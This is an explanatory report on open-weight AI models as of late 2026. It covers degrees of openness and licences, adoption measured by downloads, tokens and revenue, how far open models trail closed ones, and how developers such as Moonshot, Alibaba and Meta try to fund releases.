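# Open-weight AI models under disclosure rules and commercial pressure

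## What open-weight models are and what resilience would mean

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The most famous systems are closed. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the parameters behind ChatGPT and Claude on servers they control, and customers pay to send requests to the models. Meta brought the open approach into wide commercial use with Llama 2 in July 2023, and the Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention to it with R1 in January 2025.

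Governments want AI developers to reveal more about how they build and test their models, and developers have to earn back the cost of training. Whether open-weight models can keep spreading under both pressures depends on what "open" and "keep spreading" mean, and people use both terms loosely.

### Weights, training and access

A language model takes in text and calculates a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its weights store what it has learned. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes weights as the numerical parameters that adjust how a model prioritises different aspects of its input.

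Training sets the weights. The developer has the model predict the next token in an enormous body of text, compares each guess with the real continuation, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve later guesses. This is the expensive part. *Introducing Olmicro*, from the American research institute Ai2, gives training times for a family of deliberately small models. The smallest, with 275 million weights, takes about a day on one server with eight Nvidia chips, and the largest, with 2.7 billion, takes about a week on sixteen such servers. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, roughly a thousand times as many as the largest Olmicro model.

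Fine-tuning continues training a finished model on a much smaller set of examples, such as a company's past support tickets, to make it better at one job. It costs a fraction of what the original training did. It also lets people remove the developer's safeguards, and much of the safety argument about open release starts from this ability.

Running a model does not change its weights, but it requires hardware with enough memory to hold them. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) gives a range of model sizes from under one billion to nearly three trillion parameters. The small ones fit on a laptop. Kimi K3 is a 1.56-terabyte download (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), which an ordinary hard drive can store, but running it takes a costly set of data-centre chips.

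Someone who uses a model only through a service, whether a chat page or an API (an interface through which other software sends requests), never holds the weights. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) defines a closed model by this arrangement, in which the user enters text and receives text back after a hidden procedure that may involve filters, unseen instructions and more than one model. With an open-weight model, the user can also read the full set of probabilities, examine the internal workings and keep an unchanging copy of the exact version they tested. Models offered through a service can change or be withdrawn. On a test of recognising prime numbers, the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 moved by up to 60% between OpenAI's March and June 2023 versions, and neither of those GPT-3.5 versions is still available.

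Open-weight models also reach many of their users through hosts, companies that run the models on their own servers and sell access. On the day Moonshot published K3's weights, Willison found seven providers offering the model through the marketplace OpenRouter, most at Moonshot's own price. A host's customer has much the same experience as a closed model's customer, but can switch hosts or run the model in-house without changing models.

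### Degrees of openness

"Open" in a product announcement may refer to quite different bundles of files and rights. From least to most open, the main arrangements are these:

| What the developer offers | Current example | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|---|
| Service only | Qwen4-Max (Alibaba) | Send inputs and receive outputs, on the developer's terms |
| Weights under a restrictive licence | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Download, run, fine-tune and share, apart from uses the licence reserves |
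| Weights under a free licence | DeepSeek V4-Pro | All of that for any purpose, including selling access |
| Weights with code and data | Olmicro (Ai2) | Also inspect the training data and repeat the training |

Restrictive licences vary a good deal, even from one developer. 虎嗅网's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), a comparison on the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes how MiniMax relaxed its terms. In April 2026 MiniMax barred commercial use of its M2.7 model without prior written permission. Two months later it let products earning up to $20 million a year use its next model, M3, in return for a label and a one-off notice. Both models have downloadable weights, but M2.7 would have been nearly useless to a small business.

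DeepSeek V4-Pro carries the MIT licence, a standard software licence that asks for little beyond keeping the copyright notice. A company may host the model, sell access to it or build a rival product on it without a word to DeepSeek. (The EU's AI Act has its own legal test for a free licence.)

With Olmicro, Ai2 published the training data, training code, evaluation results and 1,707 checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training. A researcher can go back to the point where an ability first appears, or restart training from there with a different method. Ai2's *Olmo 3* describes a larger family of models, from November 2025, that also lets users trace a model back to its training data.

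### What the Open Source Initiative requires

"Open source" is an older and narrower term than "open-weight". The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in 2024. It requires that anyone be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. These freedoms are of little use without the materials needed to modify the system properly, so the developer must also supply the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

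The data requirement is a compromise. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* sorts training data by what the law allows. If anyone may reshare the data, the developer must share it. If the data is public or for sale, the developer must explain where to get it. If nobody may share the data, as with patients' files, the developer must describe it in enough detail that a hospital could assemble a matching set of its own. Some critics wanted to require full access to all training data, but the Initiative replied that such a rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. This is a good answer for medicine, but perhaps less good for ordinary web text, where the obstacle is mostly uncertainty about copyright and the exemption mainly spares developers a legal risk.

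Even with the compromise, most models that people call open source do not meet the definition. When it was released, The Decoder pointed out that Meta's Llama and many other models did not meet it. Volunteers who tested existing systems against the definition passed Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5, but failed Llama 2, Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral because of missing components, unsuitable legal terms or both. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none of them includes the data recipe that the definition requires.

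A model with an MIT licence and undisclosed training data is free to use but is not open source under the Open Source Initiative's AI definition. The Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) reports that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's survey carry a licence the Initiative approves, but adds that this alone does not satisfy the definition. The definition also requires code and data information, even when a developer describes only the weights as open source.

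Not everyone accepts the Initiative as the judge. OpenUK, a British industry body, argues in its *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) that the definition "did not gain support" and that grading each component of a model separately is likely the better approach. OpenUK is hardly neutral, having partnered with Meta on the launch of Llama 2, one of the models that failed. But Mozilla's count supports OpenUK's criticism. None of sixteen prominent releases meets the definition, so the definition shows what the Initiative would like developers to do but does little to distinguish those releases from one another. Calling a model "open-weight" claims much less, and anyone can check the claim by looking for the weights.

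### Three hard cases

Whether a model counts as open is less clear when its licence restricts larger companies, as the licence in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* does. Any company that sells access to language models and whose group revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve consecutive months needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it makes commercial use of K3. Purely internal use is exempt. 虎嗅网 points out that, because the threshold counts all of the group's revenue, a start-up that earns $19 million entirely from selling model access owes Moonshot nothing, while a large cloud company that has only just begun to offer K3 needs a contract immediately. The newsletter Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. SiliconFlow, China's largest independent host, is well below it, with revenue of about $7.7 million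 in 2025.

K3 is open-weight because anyone can download it, but some users must ask permission, so it is not open source. Willison notes that Moonshot consistently writes "open weight" in its own materials. By the same reasoning, MiniMax's video model H3 is also open-weight, even though its licence excludes the United States, the European Union, Britain and South Korea.

A model should count as open-weight from the day its weights are published, because a promise to publish them is not binding. Moonshot launched K3 on its own platform on 16 July 2026, and SiliconANGLE's *China's Moonshot throws down the gauntlet with Kimi K3* (2026) called it the world's largest open-weights model that same day, but the weights came out only on 27 July. K3 was a closed model for those eleven days. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that Moonshot stopped taking new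 subscriptions within days of the launch because it had run out of computing capacity. No other company could serve the customers it turned away, because none had the weights. Mozilla's ranking of leading models has a separate category for "weights promised, not shipped", which seems the right way to treat models in K3's position during that period.

Alibaba releases its Qwen models on different terms. In the 3.8 generation, from August 2026, the mid-sized Qwen3.8-27B has the free Apache 2.0 licence, and the largest model, Qwen3.8-Max, has downloadable weights with a $50 million revenue threshold for certain businesses. On 16 November Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max as a service only. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts this with earlier Qwen flagships. The contrast is real but rests on a short history. According to a post on the Korean PyTorch forum, *Qwen,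 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), Qwen3.8-Max was the first Max model whose weights Alibaba had published. Alibaba plans to open the small and medium Qwen4 models later, as 钛媒体's *阿里正式发布Qwen4* reports. Whether Qwen is open therefore depends on the model. A company can publish dozens of small models while holding back the one that competes with the best closed systems, usually because customers will pay for it.

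### The two parts of resilience

Open-weight models would be resilient if people kept using the ones already published and developers kept publishing new ones good enough to compete, though either can happen without the other.

Published models are very hard to withdraw. Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models "come with no undo button", because anyone can copy and redistribute the files indefinitely. Meta, for example, shared the first Llama in early 2023 under a research-only licence, and the model leaked within a week, according to OpenUK. Hugging Face, the main public library for AI models, now holds more than three million models, over 170,000 of them derived from Alibaba's Qwen, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026). If Alibaba deleted every file it has posted, most of those derivatives would be unaffected.

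An open-weight model's files can survive even if many businesses stop using it. A government could order Hugging Face, a single company that Nvidia bought in September 2026, to take models down, or it could forbid businesses to run them. Many businesses would obey. Copies on private drives would survive such an order, and people in other countries would still use the models, but a bank in the country concerned would probably switch to something else. Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers who depend on an open-weight model to store their own copy because a public one can disappear.

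New releases are much more fragile, because few organisations can make them. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's figures, compares the largest open models released in each of the first seven months of 2026. The Chinese models had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters. In five of those months, the largest original American model had fewer than 130 billion, and most of the American releases above 100 billion were adaptations of Chinese models. Even a large number of models on Hugging Face can therefore depend on a handful of developers, each of which needs money for training, access to advanced chips, and permission from its management and its government. Alibaba's decision about Qwen4-Max removed one of the strongest candidates from the supply in a single day.

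If such decisions became widespread, K3 and V4-Pro would work next year exactly as they do now. But closed models would improve, and the lag (the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed one) would grow until open models were useful mainly for easier or more private work.

Developers who make these choices face disclosure duties and a need for revenue. Disclosure duties are legal obligations to tell the public, a regulator or business customers how a model was made, tested or safeguarded. They may cover information that even a developer that publishes its weights has never released. Developers need revenue to cover the cost of training, but once one publishes a model's weights, any host can sell access to that model unless the licence prevents it.

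## How widely open-weight models are used and how far they trail closed ones

Nobody has a full count of open-weight model use. OpenAI can log every request to ChatGPT, but the developer of an open-weight model can't see how people use it once they have copied its files to their own machines. Researchers use four partial measures: downloads, derivative models, tokens processed and revenue. These can give very different results. According to OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026), open-weight models processed 78% of the tokens on that marketplace in late November 2026 but earned about a quarter of the revenue.

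### Downloads and derivative models

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which grew out of a campaign for more investment in open models, contains the most detailed count of downloads. Lambert and Brand track about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT, excluding image generators and other specialised models. Hugging Face gave them monthly figures for six leading developers from November 2023 to July 2025, and since then their own program has recorded every model's running total daily. They remove abnormal spikes from the older figures and assign each model to the region where its developer is headquartered.

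| Developer's region | Total downloads by March 2025 | Total downloads by March 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 1.15 billion | 11.9-fold |
| United States | 177 million | 723 million | 4.1-fold |
| Europe | 65 million | 163 million | 2.5-fold |
| All three | 339 million | 2.04 billion | 6-fold |

Chinese models passed American ones in late July 2025. Most of their lead belongs to Alibaba's Qwen, with 942 million downloads by March 2026 against 476 million for Meta's Llama. (Lambert and Brand also mention a total of over 3 billion for the models they track. They do not explain the difference, which may come from the spikes they removed.)

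Downloads are a weak measure of use because Hugging Face logs one whenever any program requests a model's files. Automated software tests may download the same model each time someone changes the code. Testers prefer small models because they load quickly and can stand in for larger models with the same design. Lambert and Brand note that a model with 1.5 billion parameters routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion. Models under 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of all the downloads they count. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models were downloaded 32.9 million times, as many as all models from six other developers combined, including OpenAI, Nvidia and Mistral.

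Private copying makes download counts understate use. A company that downloads DeepSeek-R1 once and copies it to a thousand servers adds only one download to the total. Cloud companies also keep their own copies, and some users download from other libraries, such as ModelScope in China. Repeated fetching mostly inflates the figures for small models, while private copying probably hides more of the use of large ones, so the two errors do not cancel out. Download totals are therefore least reliable for large models, which are the ones that compete with closed systems.

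Lambert and Brand correct for size by comparing each model with others of its class at the same age. Their Relative Adoption Metric is

RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)

where D is the number of downloads that model m has t days after release, and C₁₀ is the tenth-highest count at the same age among leading models in size class b. Qwen3.5-4B, for example, had 2.4 million downloads after 30 days. The tenth-placed model in its class had 500,000 at that age, so Qwen3.5-4B scored 4.8. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 20.3 after 180 days, while DeepSeek V3.2, in a larger class, never reached 1. American developers publish fewer models, but a good one still finds users quickly. The metric leaves the problem of private copies where it was.

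Counts of derivative models are harder to inflate by accident, since someone has to fine-tune or adapt a model and upload the result. Lambert and Brand identify derivatives from a label in which the uploader names the parent model. They exclude those with five or fewer downloads and those that only repackage the parent to run on a laptop. Chinese models' share of new derivatives rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026, while European models' share fell from 58% in January 2024 to 4%. Llama's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and was still 11% in February 2026, though Meta had released few models in the previous year.

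The derivative count omits models that companies fine-tune and keep private, which probably include most of the commercially valuable work. It also counts a derivative with six downloads the same as one with a million, and spam can distort it, as happened in June 2024.

### Tokens processed

Token counts reflect actual use more closely, because they measure how much models have read and written. The best public figures come from OpenRouter, where customers reach hundreds of open and closed models through one account. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens, concentrating on the year to November 2025. They all work for OpenRouter or for Andreessen Horowitz, one of its investors. They saw the length, timing and price of requests but not the text.

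Open-weight models' share of the tokens reached about a third by late 2025. It jumped when developers released strong models such as DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 and stayed up afterwards, which suggests that people kept using the models after trying them. More than half of the open-weight tokens went to role-play and storytelling, where users like models with fewer content filters. Programming accounted for another 15 to 20%.

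Aubakirova and colleagues found that a model's price barely predicted its use, measured in total tokens. In their log-log fit, a 10% lower price went with only 0.5 to 0.7% more use, and at that rate a model at half the price would be used about 4% more. They conclude that people use closed models for high-value tasks and open ones for cheap, high-volume work.

The chart compares different models, however, and the expensive ones are often better. The line could be flat even if customers cared a great deal about price, as long as they also cared about quality and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The chart cannot show what customers would do if a cheap model became good enough.

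Aubakirova and colleagues described an open-weight share of roughly 30% as the current equilibrium. OpenRouter measured the share at 31% in the first week of December 2025, but at 73% in the week of 9 November 2026 and 78% two weeks later. The average price of a million paid tokens fell from $0.88 to $0.14 between early January and late November 2026. OpenRouter attributes 28% of that fall to customers moving to cheaper open-weight models (凤凰网科技, *OpenRouter年度报告*, 2026) and 33% to the reuse of stored input, for which hosts charge less. Price seems to matter a good deal to customers once a model is good enough.

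Much of the new traffic comes from agents, programs in which a model works through a task in many steps and uses other software. At each step the agent usually sends the earlier instructions, files and results back to the model. In October 2026 the average agent request carried 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a request from an account that behaved like a person. Agents accounted for 79% of OpenRouter's tokens in November but only 21% of its requests. Token shares therefore mostly show which models people choose for agents, and one programmer with a busy agent can use more tokens than many people chatting.

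Open-weight usage can be concentrated in very few models. In the week to 7 December 2026, OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* put one version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash first with 77.8 trillion tokens and another version second with 13 trillion. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was fourth with 9.8 trillion. Seven of the ten most-used developers of open-weight models on OpenRouter are Chinese, and 凤凰网科技 puts their combined share of open-weight tokens at 83%.

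Llama had 37.4% of the open-weight tokens on OpenRouter in January 2025, according to Lambert and Brand, but by August no Llama model was in the monthly top ten. Yet Llama 3.1 8B, released in July 2024, was still the most-downloaded model of its size in May 2026, with 152 million downloads in all. Old models seem to be still used for fine-tuning, testing and private purposes, while hosted traffic goes to recent releases. If developers stopped publishing competitive models, open-weight models' share of tokens would probably fall long before their downloads did.

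### Revenue and the $25 billion estimate

Token counts treat a cheap token and an expensive one alike. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, put prices on them, using daily OpenRouter data from May to September 2025. Closed models had about 80% of the tokens and 96% of the revenue. In one September week the closed models among the ten largest developers brought in $4.2 million and the open ones $142,000. Weighted by use, closed models cost roughly six times as much. (Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, gives averages of $1.86 and $0.23 per million tokens, which is a ratio of eight.)

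Nagle and Yue then estimated how much customers could have saved by switching from closed models to open ones that cost less and scored higher on benchmarks. In their simulation, OpenRouter customers would have saved $104 million to $146 million in 2025, or 57 to 80% of their total spending there. Nagle and Yue applied the same rate of saving to the whole market for access to language models, which the investment firm Menlo Ventures put at $35.1 billion. This gave their preferred estimate of $24.8 billion a year. Under other market estimates and assumptions, the figure ranged from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

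The estimate's weak step is scaling up from OpenRouter, which handled just under 1% of the market. Nagle and Yue argue that this makes their estimate conservative, since people who choose a service built for switching between models are more likely than most to try open ones. That is reasonable, but it doesn't address the simulation's other assumptions, that switching takes no money or effort and that customers should care only about price and benchmark scores. *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* (Nagle, 2025) lists several other considerations: teams have tuned their work to one model's habits, closed providers may offer contractual assurances, and some buyers worry about Chinese models. The $25 billion is better read as what customers pay for those considerations, plus an unknown amount of waste. Nagle advises the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software.

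Nagle and Yue also simulated the opposite case, in which open models disappeared, and estimated that users of those models would have had to spend between $350 million and $1.23 billion more. Open models were therefore saving customers far less in 2025 than they could have.

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (Taboga, 2026) estimates that the share of OpenRouter tokens going to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62% in one week of January 2026 to 23% in one week of July. The 23% is not directly comparable with the earlier 80%, which covered every closed model, because the other 77% in July includes closed models from other companies as well as open ones. The January and July figures do use the same measure, so the 39-point fall between them is not due to a difference in definitions.

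Over those six months, use of the four companies' closed models rose from 4.6 trillion tokens a week to 13.2 trillion. Their share fell because the whole marketplace grew faster, from 7.5 trillion tokens a week to 58 trillion. Open-weight models gained mostly from new work, while closed models grew more slowly.

Open-weight models' share of spending on OpenRouter rose from about 4% in mid-2025 to slightly over a quarter in late 2026, though the two studies behind these figures calculate spending differently. That is still well below their 78% share of tokens. Counting free use, the average open-weight token cost about a tenth as much as a closed one.

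### What the marketplace leaves out

Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reports a similar shift at Vercel, which runs a competing gateway to many models. Open-weight models processed 56% of the gateway's tokens in August 2026. The trend is therefore unlikely to be limited to one company's customers, but both services attract developers who want to switch between models easily.

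Most spending happens outside OpenRouter. Large companies often sign contracts directly with OpenAI or Anthropic, and hundreds of millions of people use chat apps that don't go through a marketplace. OpenRouter's data also omits open-weight models run on laptops and company servers. Aubakirova and colleagues warn that small models are the ones people most often run themselves, so their total use may have grown even as their share on OpenRouter shrank. Nobody can say which omission is larger in tokens. The answer is clearer for revenue, because contracts and subscriptions bring closed developers a great deal of money, while a model running on its user's own computer earns its developer nothing.

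Good figures for business use are scarce, and the evidence is largely individual cases. Taboga mentions Lindy, a start-up that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. *The best AI you can own is Chinese* (Ferrari, 2026) reports that Microsoft said in June 2026 it was evaluating a fine-tuned DeepSeek V4, or another open model, as a cheaper way to run its Copilot Cowork agent. Taboga also notes that banks, hospitals and public bodies need documented data handling and a supplier they can hold liable. A downloaded file provides neither, though a hosting company might provide both for a fee. These cases show that serious buyers are interested, but they cannot be used to estimate market share.

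### How far behind open-weight models are

How far open-weight models trail closed ones can be measured in time or in points. If a closed model scores 60 on a test in January and the first open-weight model to reach 60 appears in May, the lag is four months, however high closed models score by then. The gap in points is how much lower the best open-weight model scores than the best closed one on a given day. The same gap can mean a longer lag when progress is slower.

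For each week, Nagle and Yue took the best closed model available and counted the weeks until an open model matched it. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, the average lag fell from 27 weeks in the first half of 2024 to 17 in the second half and 13 in the first half of 2025. The weekly figure jumps when a new closed model appears, then shrinks as the date of the match approaches. If no open model has matched the newest closed models yet, their lag is unknown, and leaving them out of any such calculation makes the average look shorter than it is.

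More recent estimates put open models about four months behind closed ones. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, on which Mozilla reports an average gap of 8 points, or about four months. On 1 September 2026 the gap was 5 points. Mozilla also estimated a lag of about 4.4 months using data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Since the task length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, at any given time they can handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long as open models can.

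Mozilla estimates the doubling time for open models at only 3.9 months. If open and closed models both continued at their current rates, open models would catch up in about eleven months. This forecast is sensitive to small changes in the estimate. If the doubling time for open models were 4.5 months, catching up would take about twenty months.

On 1 September, the best open-weight model was three points behind the best closed model on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs its own tests of models. Closed models held the first four places and open ones the next four. Taboga puts the gap at about five points just before Kimi K3 was released in July. Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since 1 September, so the three-point figure is already out of date. An average over several rounds of releases, such as Epoch's figure of four months, goes out of date more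 slowly.

Models that score the same on a benchmark can still differ in practice. Taboga compares what it cost to run the whole Artificial Analysis index on different models. K3's price per token was 70% lower than that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but K3 used about twice as many output tokens as the typical model, so the full run was only 57% cheaper. K3 also produced text at less than half Fable 5's speed. An overall figure averages over many skills, so the lag in one of them, such as hacking, may be quite different.

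How much a four-month lag matters depends on the work. A company sorting support emails can wait four months for a better open-weight model or do without one, but a company that sells a coding assistant may lose customers in that time, which gives it a reason to pay ten times as much per token for a closed model. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) identifies the models that no rival beat on both cost and accuracy, using prices up to November 2025 and scores on GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA. Much of this group at low and medium cost was open-weight, while most of the models with the fewest errors were closed.

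## Who pays for a model that is given away

The low prices that draw customers to open-weight models leave their developers short of money. The developer of a closed model recovers the cost of training by charging more per token than it spends on computing. An open-weight developer can do the same only until a hosting company that didn't pay for the training offers the same model for less.

Estimated training costs vary widely between models. Taboga cites the Stanford AI Index, which put the cost of computing to train Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024, at about $170 million. The base model behind DeepSeek's R1 cost an estimated $5.6 million, and the later stage that taught it to reason cost $294,000. The base-model figure excludes earlier research and trial runs, and outside analysts have doubted DeepSeek's claims.

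Suppose a developer has $170 million to recover, and competition from hosts leaves it a profit of ten cents per million tokens. It would have to sell 1.7 quadrillion tokens, about 29 weeks of all the traffic on OpenRouter at its July 2026 volume. A ten-cent profit is a generous assumption, because the average price on OpenRouter was 14 cents per million tokens by late November, before subtracting any costs.

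*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), a policy paper from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, argues that competition among hosts pushes prices toward the cost of computing. Taboga likewise argues that R1's price could not stay far above the cost of renting chips once anyone could serve the model.

When someone else hosts an open-weight model, its developer loses information as well as revenue. The host keeps the records of customers' questions and corrections, which could have helped the developer train its next model.

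### Why companies publish anyway

Most companies that publish weights hope to earn money from something else. Nvidia is the simplest case because it sells chips, which anyone who trains or runs a model needs. It publishes the Nemotron models, sometimes with their training data and recipes. Taboga reports that Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion between the spring of 2025 and the spring of 2026. A $170 million training run would equal about 0.2% of revenue in that later quarter. Closed models also run on Nvidia's chips, so the company does not depend on open models outcompeting them, but it does benefit from having many customers instead of a few very large ones.

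Alibaba rents out servers. According to 凤凰网's *开源AI“免费午餐”结束？* (2026), developers traditionally paid to run Qwen on Alibaba's cloud but could mostly run it free in their own data centres. The free model brought in cloud customers, and Alibaba could afford to earn nothing from developers who ran it themselves.

Z.ai, a Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu, relies on selling access to its GLM models, and the published weights are in effect its advertising. A programmer who tries GLM on a rented server may later pay Z.ai for the hosted version, which in July cost $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. The French developer Mistral sells more to companies and public bodies that want a European supplier and often run the model on their own servers. Open weights protect these customers because they keep a working model if Mistral fails or raises its prices.

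Moonshot has too few chips to serve everyone who wants Kimi K3. Kyle Chan, a researcher Krywko interviewed, argues that publishing the weights lets such a company use computing capacity that others have already built. Its model can then spread and gain influence even though the company could not have bought those servers itself.

OpenAI's reasons were more defensive. In August 2025, seven months after R1, it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that need little hardware. Taboga compares this with how software companies responded to free alternatives. Microsoft, long hostile to the free operating system Linux, came to sell and support it on its own cloud. Similarly, OpenAI can offer a free model for simple work, where Chinese models would otherwise have no competition, and keep charging for its best models. This weakens rivals at little cost to OpenAI as long as gpt-oss stays well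 behind its paid models.

Governments have their own reasons to want national models in wide use. Taboga describes Chinese support through state investment funds, public computing centres and vouchers that lower the price of computing power, but warns against assuming that a subsidy explains any particular model's low price, since efficient engineering or commercial strategy could too. Vouchers and investment help closed developers as much as open ones, so this support explains how Chinese companies can afford to train large models better than it explains why they give them away.

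Open-weight models depend on sponsors in a way that free software did not. Volunteers wrote much of the early free software, and a project could survive the loss of any one company. A model with trillions of parameters is too large for volunteers to train in their spare time, so each new generation needs a sponsor. A sponsor that publishes the weights for commercial reasons can stop when its business changes.

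### Meta and Alibaba change course

Meta has twice changed its mind about giving its models away. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Llama gave Meta influence over the wider industry while rivals earned more by selling access to closed models. In April 2026 Meta introduced Muse Spark and kept its architecture and code private. Quartz (2026) called this a departure from Llama, though Meta said it hoped to open later versions.

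In July Meta began charging businesses for access to a model for the first time. Muse Spark 1.1 cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic charged $25 to $50 per million output tokens for comparable closed models. *Meta Sparks A Price War* quotes Zuckerberg as saying that other labs' pricing "is very extreme and has very high margins", and points out that Meta can cover its own costs with advertising revenue. Low prices, like free weights, hurt rivals that depend on selling model access.

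Meta returned to open weights on 10 August with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model under the free Apache 2.0 licence. Its engineers trained Glimmer on the outputs of the larger Muse Spark, a method called distillation. The same day, Zuckerberg published an essay arguing that a few companies should not control powerful AI and that American open models should be the best in the world. Nolan suggests two less idealistic motives: Meta's recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and its investors wanted reassurance.

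Meta also promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot of its struggling AI* (2026) reported that the release would come within a few weeks, but it took nine weeks. Meta announced it on 15 October in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The model has 816 billion parameters, more than six times as many as the largest original American open model had in most earlier months of the year. Its licence has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use it free, which implies that some must pay.

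Meta now sells access to its models as well as publishing weights, so it has not gone back to the Llama strategy. It has also shown that it can withdraw and restore open releases within six months, which matters to anyone planning to build on its future models.

Alibaba became more restrictive with its models. It launched Qwen3.8-Max as a service on 3 August and promised to release the weights the following week. *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models, lowering costs for global developers* (Zhang, 2026) gives the overseas price as $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. Within days, according to 凤凰网, Reuters reported that Alibaba wanted a share of the revenue that large commercial users earned from the model. The licence did set a revenue threshold. In November Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights.

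Chip shortages may have contributed. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports that Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly over the coming year. A company that cannot add servers quickly earns more from the ones it has if they run a model customers can't get elsewhere. Moonshot faces the same shortage but owns far fewer servers, so it gains more from publishing its model and letting others serve it.

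### Charging the hosts

By late 2026, some businesses had to pay to use several of the largest open-weight models. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Muse Spark Open have commercial conditions. DeepSeek V4-Pro does not, perhaps because DeepSeek belongs to a hedge fund's group of companies and may depend less on sales.

Moonshot, whose terms are the best documented, wants up to 30% of what the large hosts covered by K3's licence earn from the model. China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, says Moonshot was in early talks on such terms with the three American cloud companies in August. Moonshot already had a revenue-sharing agreement with Chinasoft International, a Chinese IT company, according to Outlook Business.

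With a fee like this, Moonshot would need far fewer tokens than in the earlier calculation. K3 costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. If nine in ten tokens are input, which is plausible for an agent that keeps rereading its files, the average price is $4.20 per million, and Moonshot's 30% would be $1.26. It could then recover $170 million from 135 trillion tokens, instead of the 1.7 quadrillion it would need at a profit of ten cents per million.

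The fee also helps explain why most of K3's first hosts charged the same as Moonshot. A host that owes 30% of its revenue has little room to cut prices. This makes K3 more like a patented drug that several companies make under licence than a free good. The fee funds future models, but it also takes away some of the price advantage that made open-weight models attractive.

It also depends on hosts obeying the licence. A large American cloud company will not risk a lawsuit over one model, but a small host in a country with weak courts might. Moonshot's best protection is K3's size. Customers who cannot run the model themselves must use a host, and hosts that can run it are large enough for Moonshot to find.

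### When running a model in-house is cheaper

Running a model in-house replaces a charge per token with a fixed monthly cost. It becomes cheaper than a paid service above a certain volume:

Q = F / (p − c)

where Q is the break-even volume in millions of tokens a month, F is the fixed monthly cost, p is the service's price per million tokens, and c is the extra cost of processing a million tokens in-house.

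Muse Glimmer is a convenient example because it runs on a personal computer. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-weights Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) explains that a model of this size normally needs about 55 gigabytes of memory, but Meta's engineers got it under 20, which fits on one consumer graphics card. If the computer costs $3,600 and lasts three years, or $100 a month, and electricity adds a flat $50 a month, then F is $150 and c is zero. The table again assumes nine input tokens for each output token and uses list prices from the second half of 2026.

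| Service replaced | Input / output price per million tokens | Average price | Break-even volume a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5.00 / $25.00 | $7.00 | 21 million tokens |
| Grok 4.5 | $2.00 / $6.00 | $2.40 | 63 million tokens |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | $1.25 / $4.25 | $1.55 | 97 million tokens |
| Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor | $0.10 / $0.20 | $0.11 | 1.4 billion tokens |

Ninety-seven million tokens sounds like a lot, but it is only about 37 average agent requests a day. One busy programmer could reach it.

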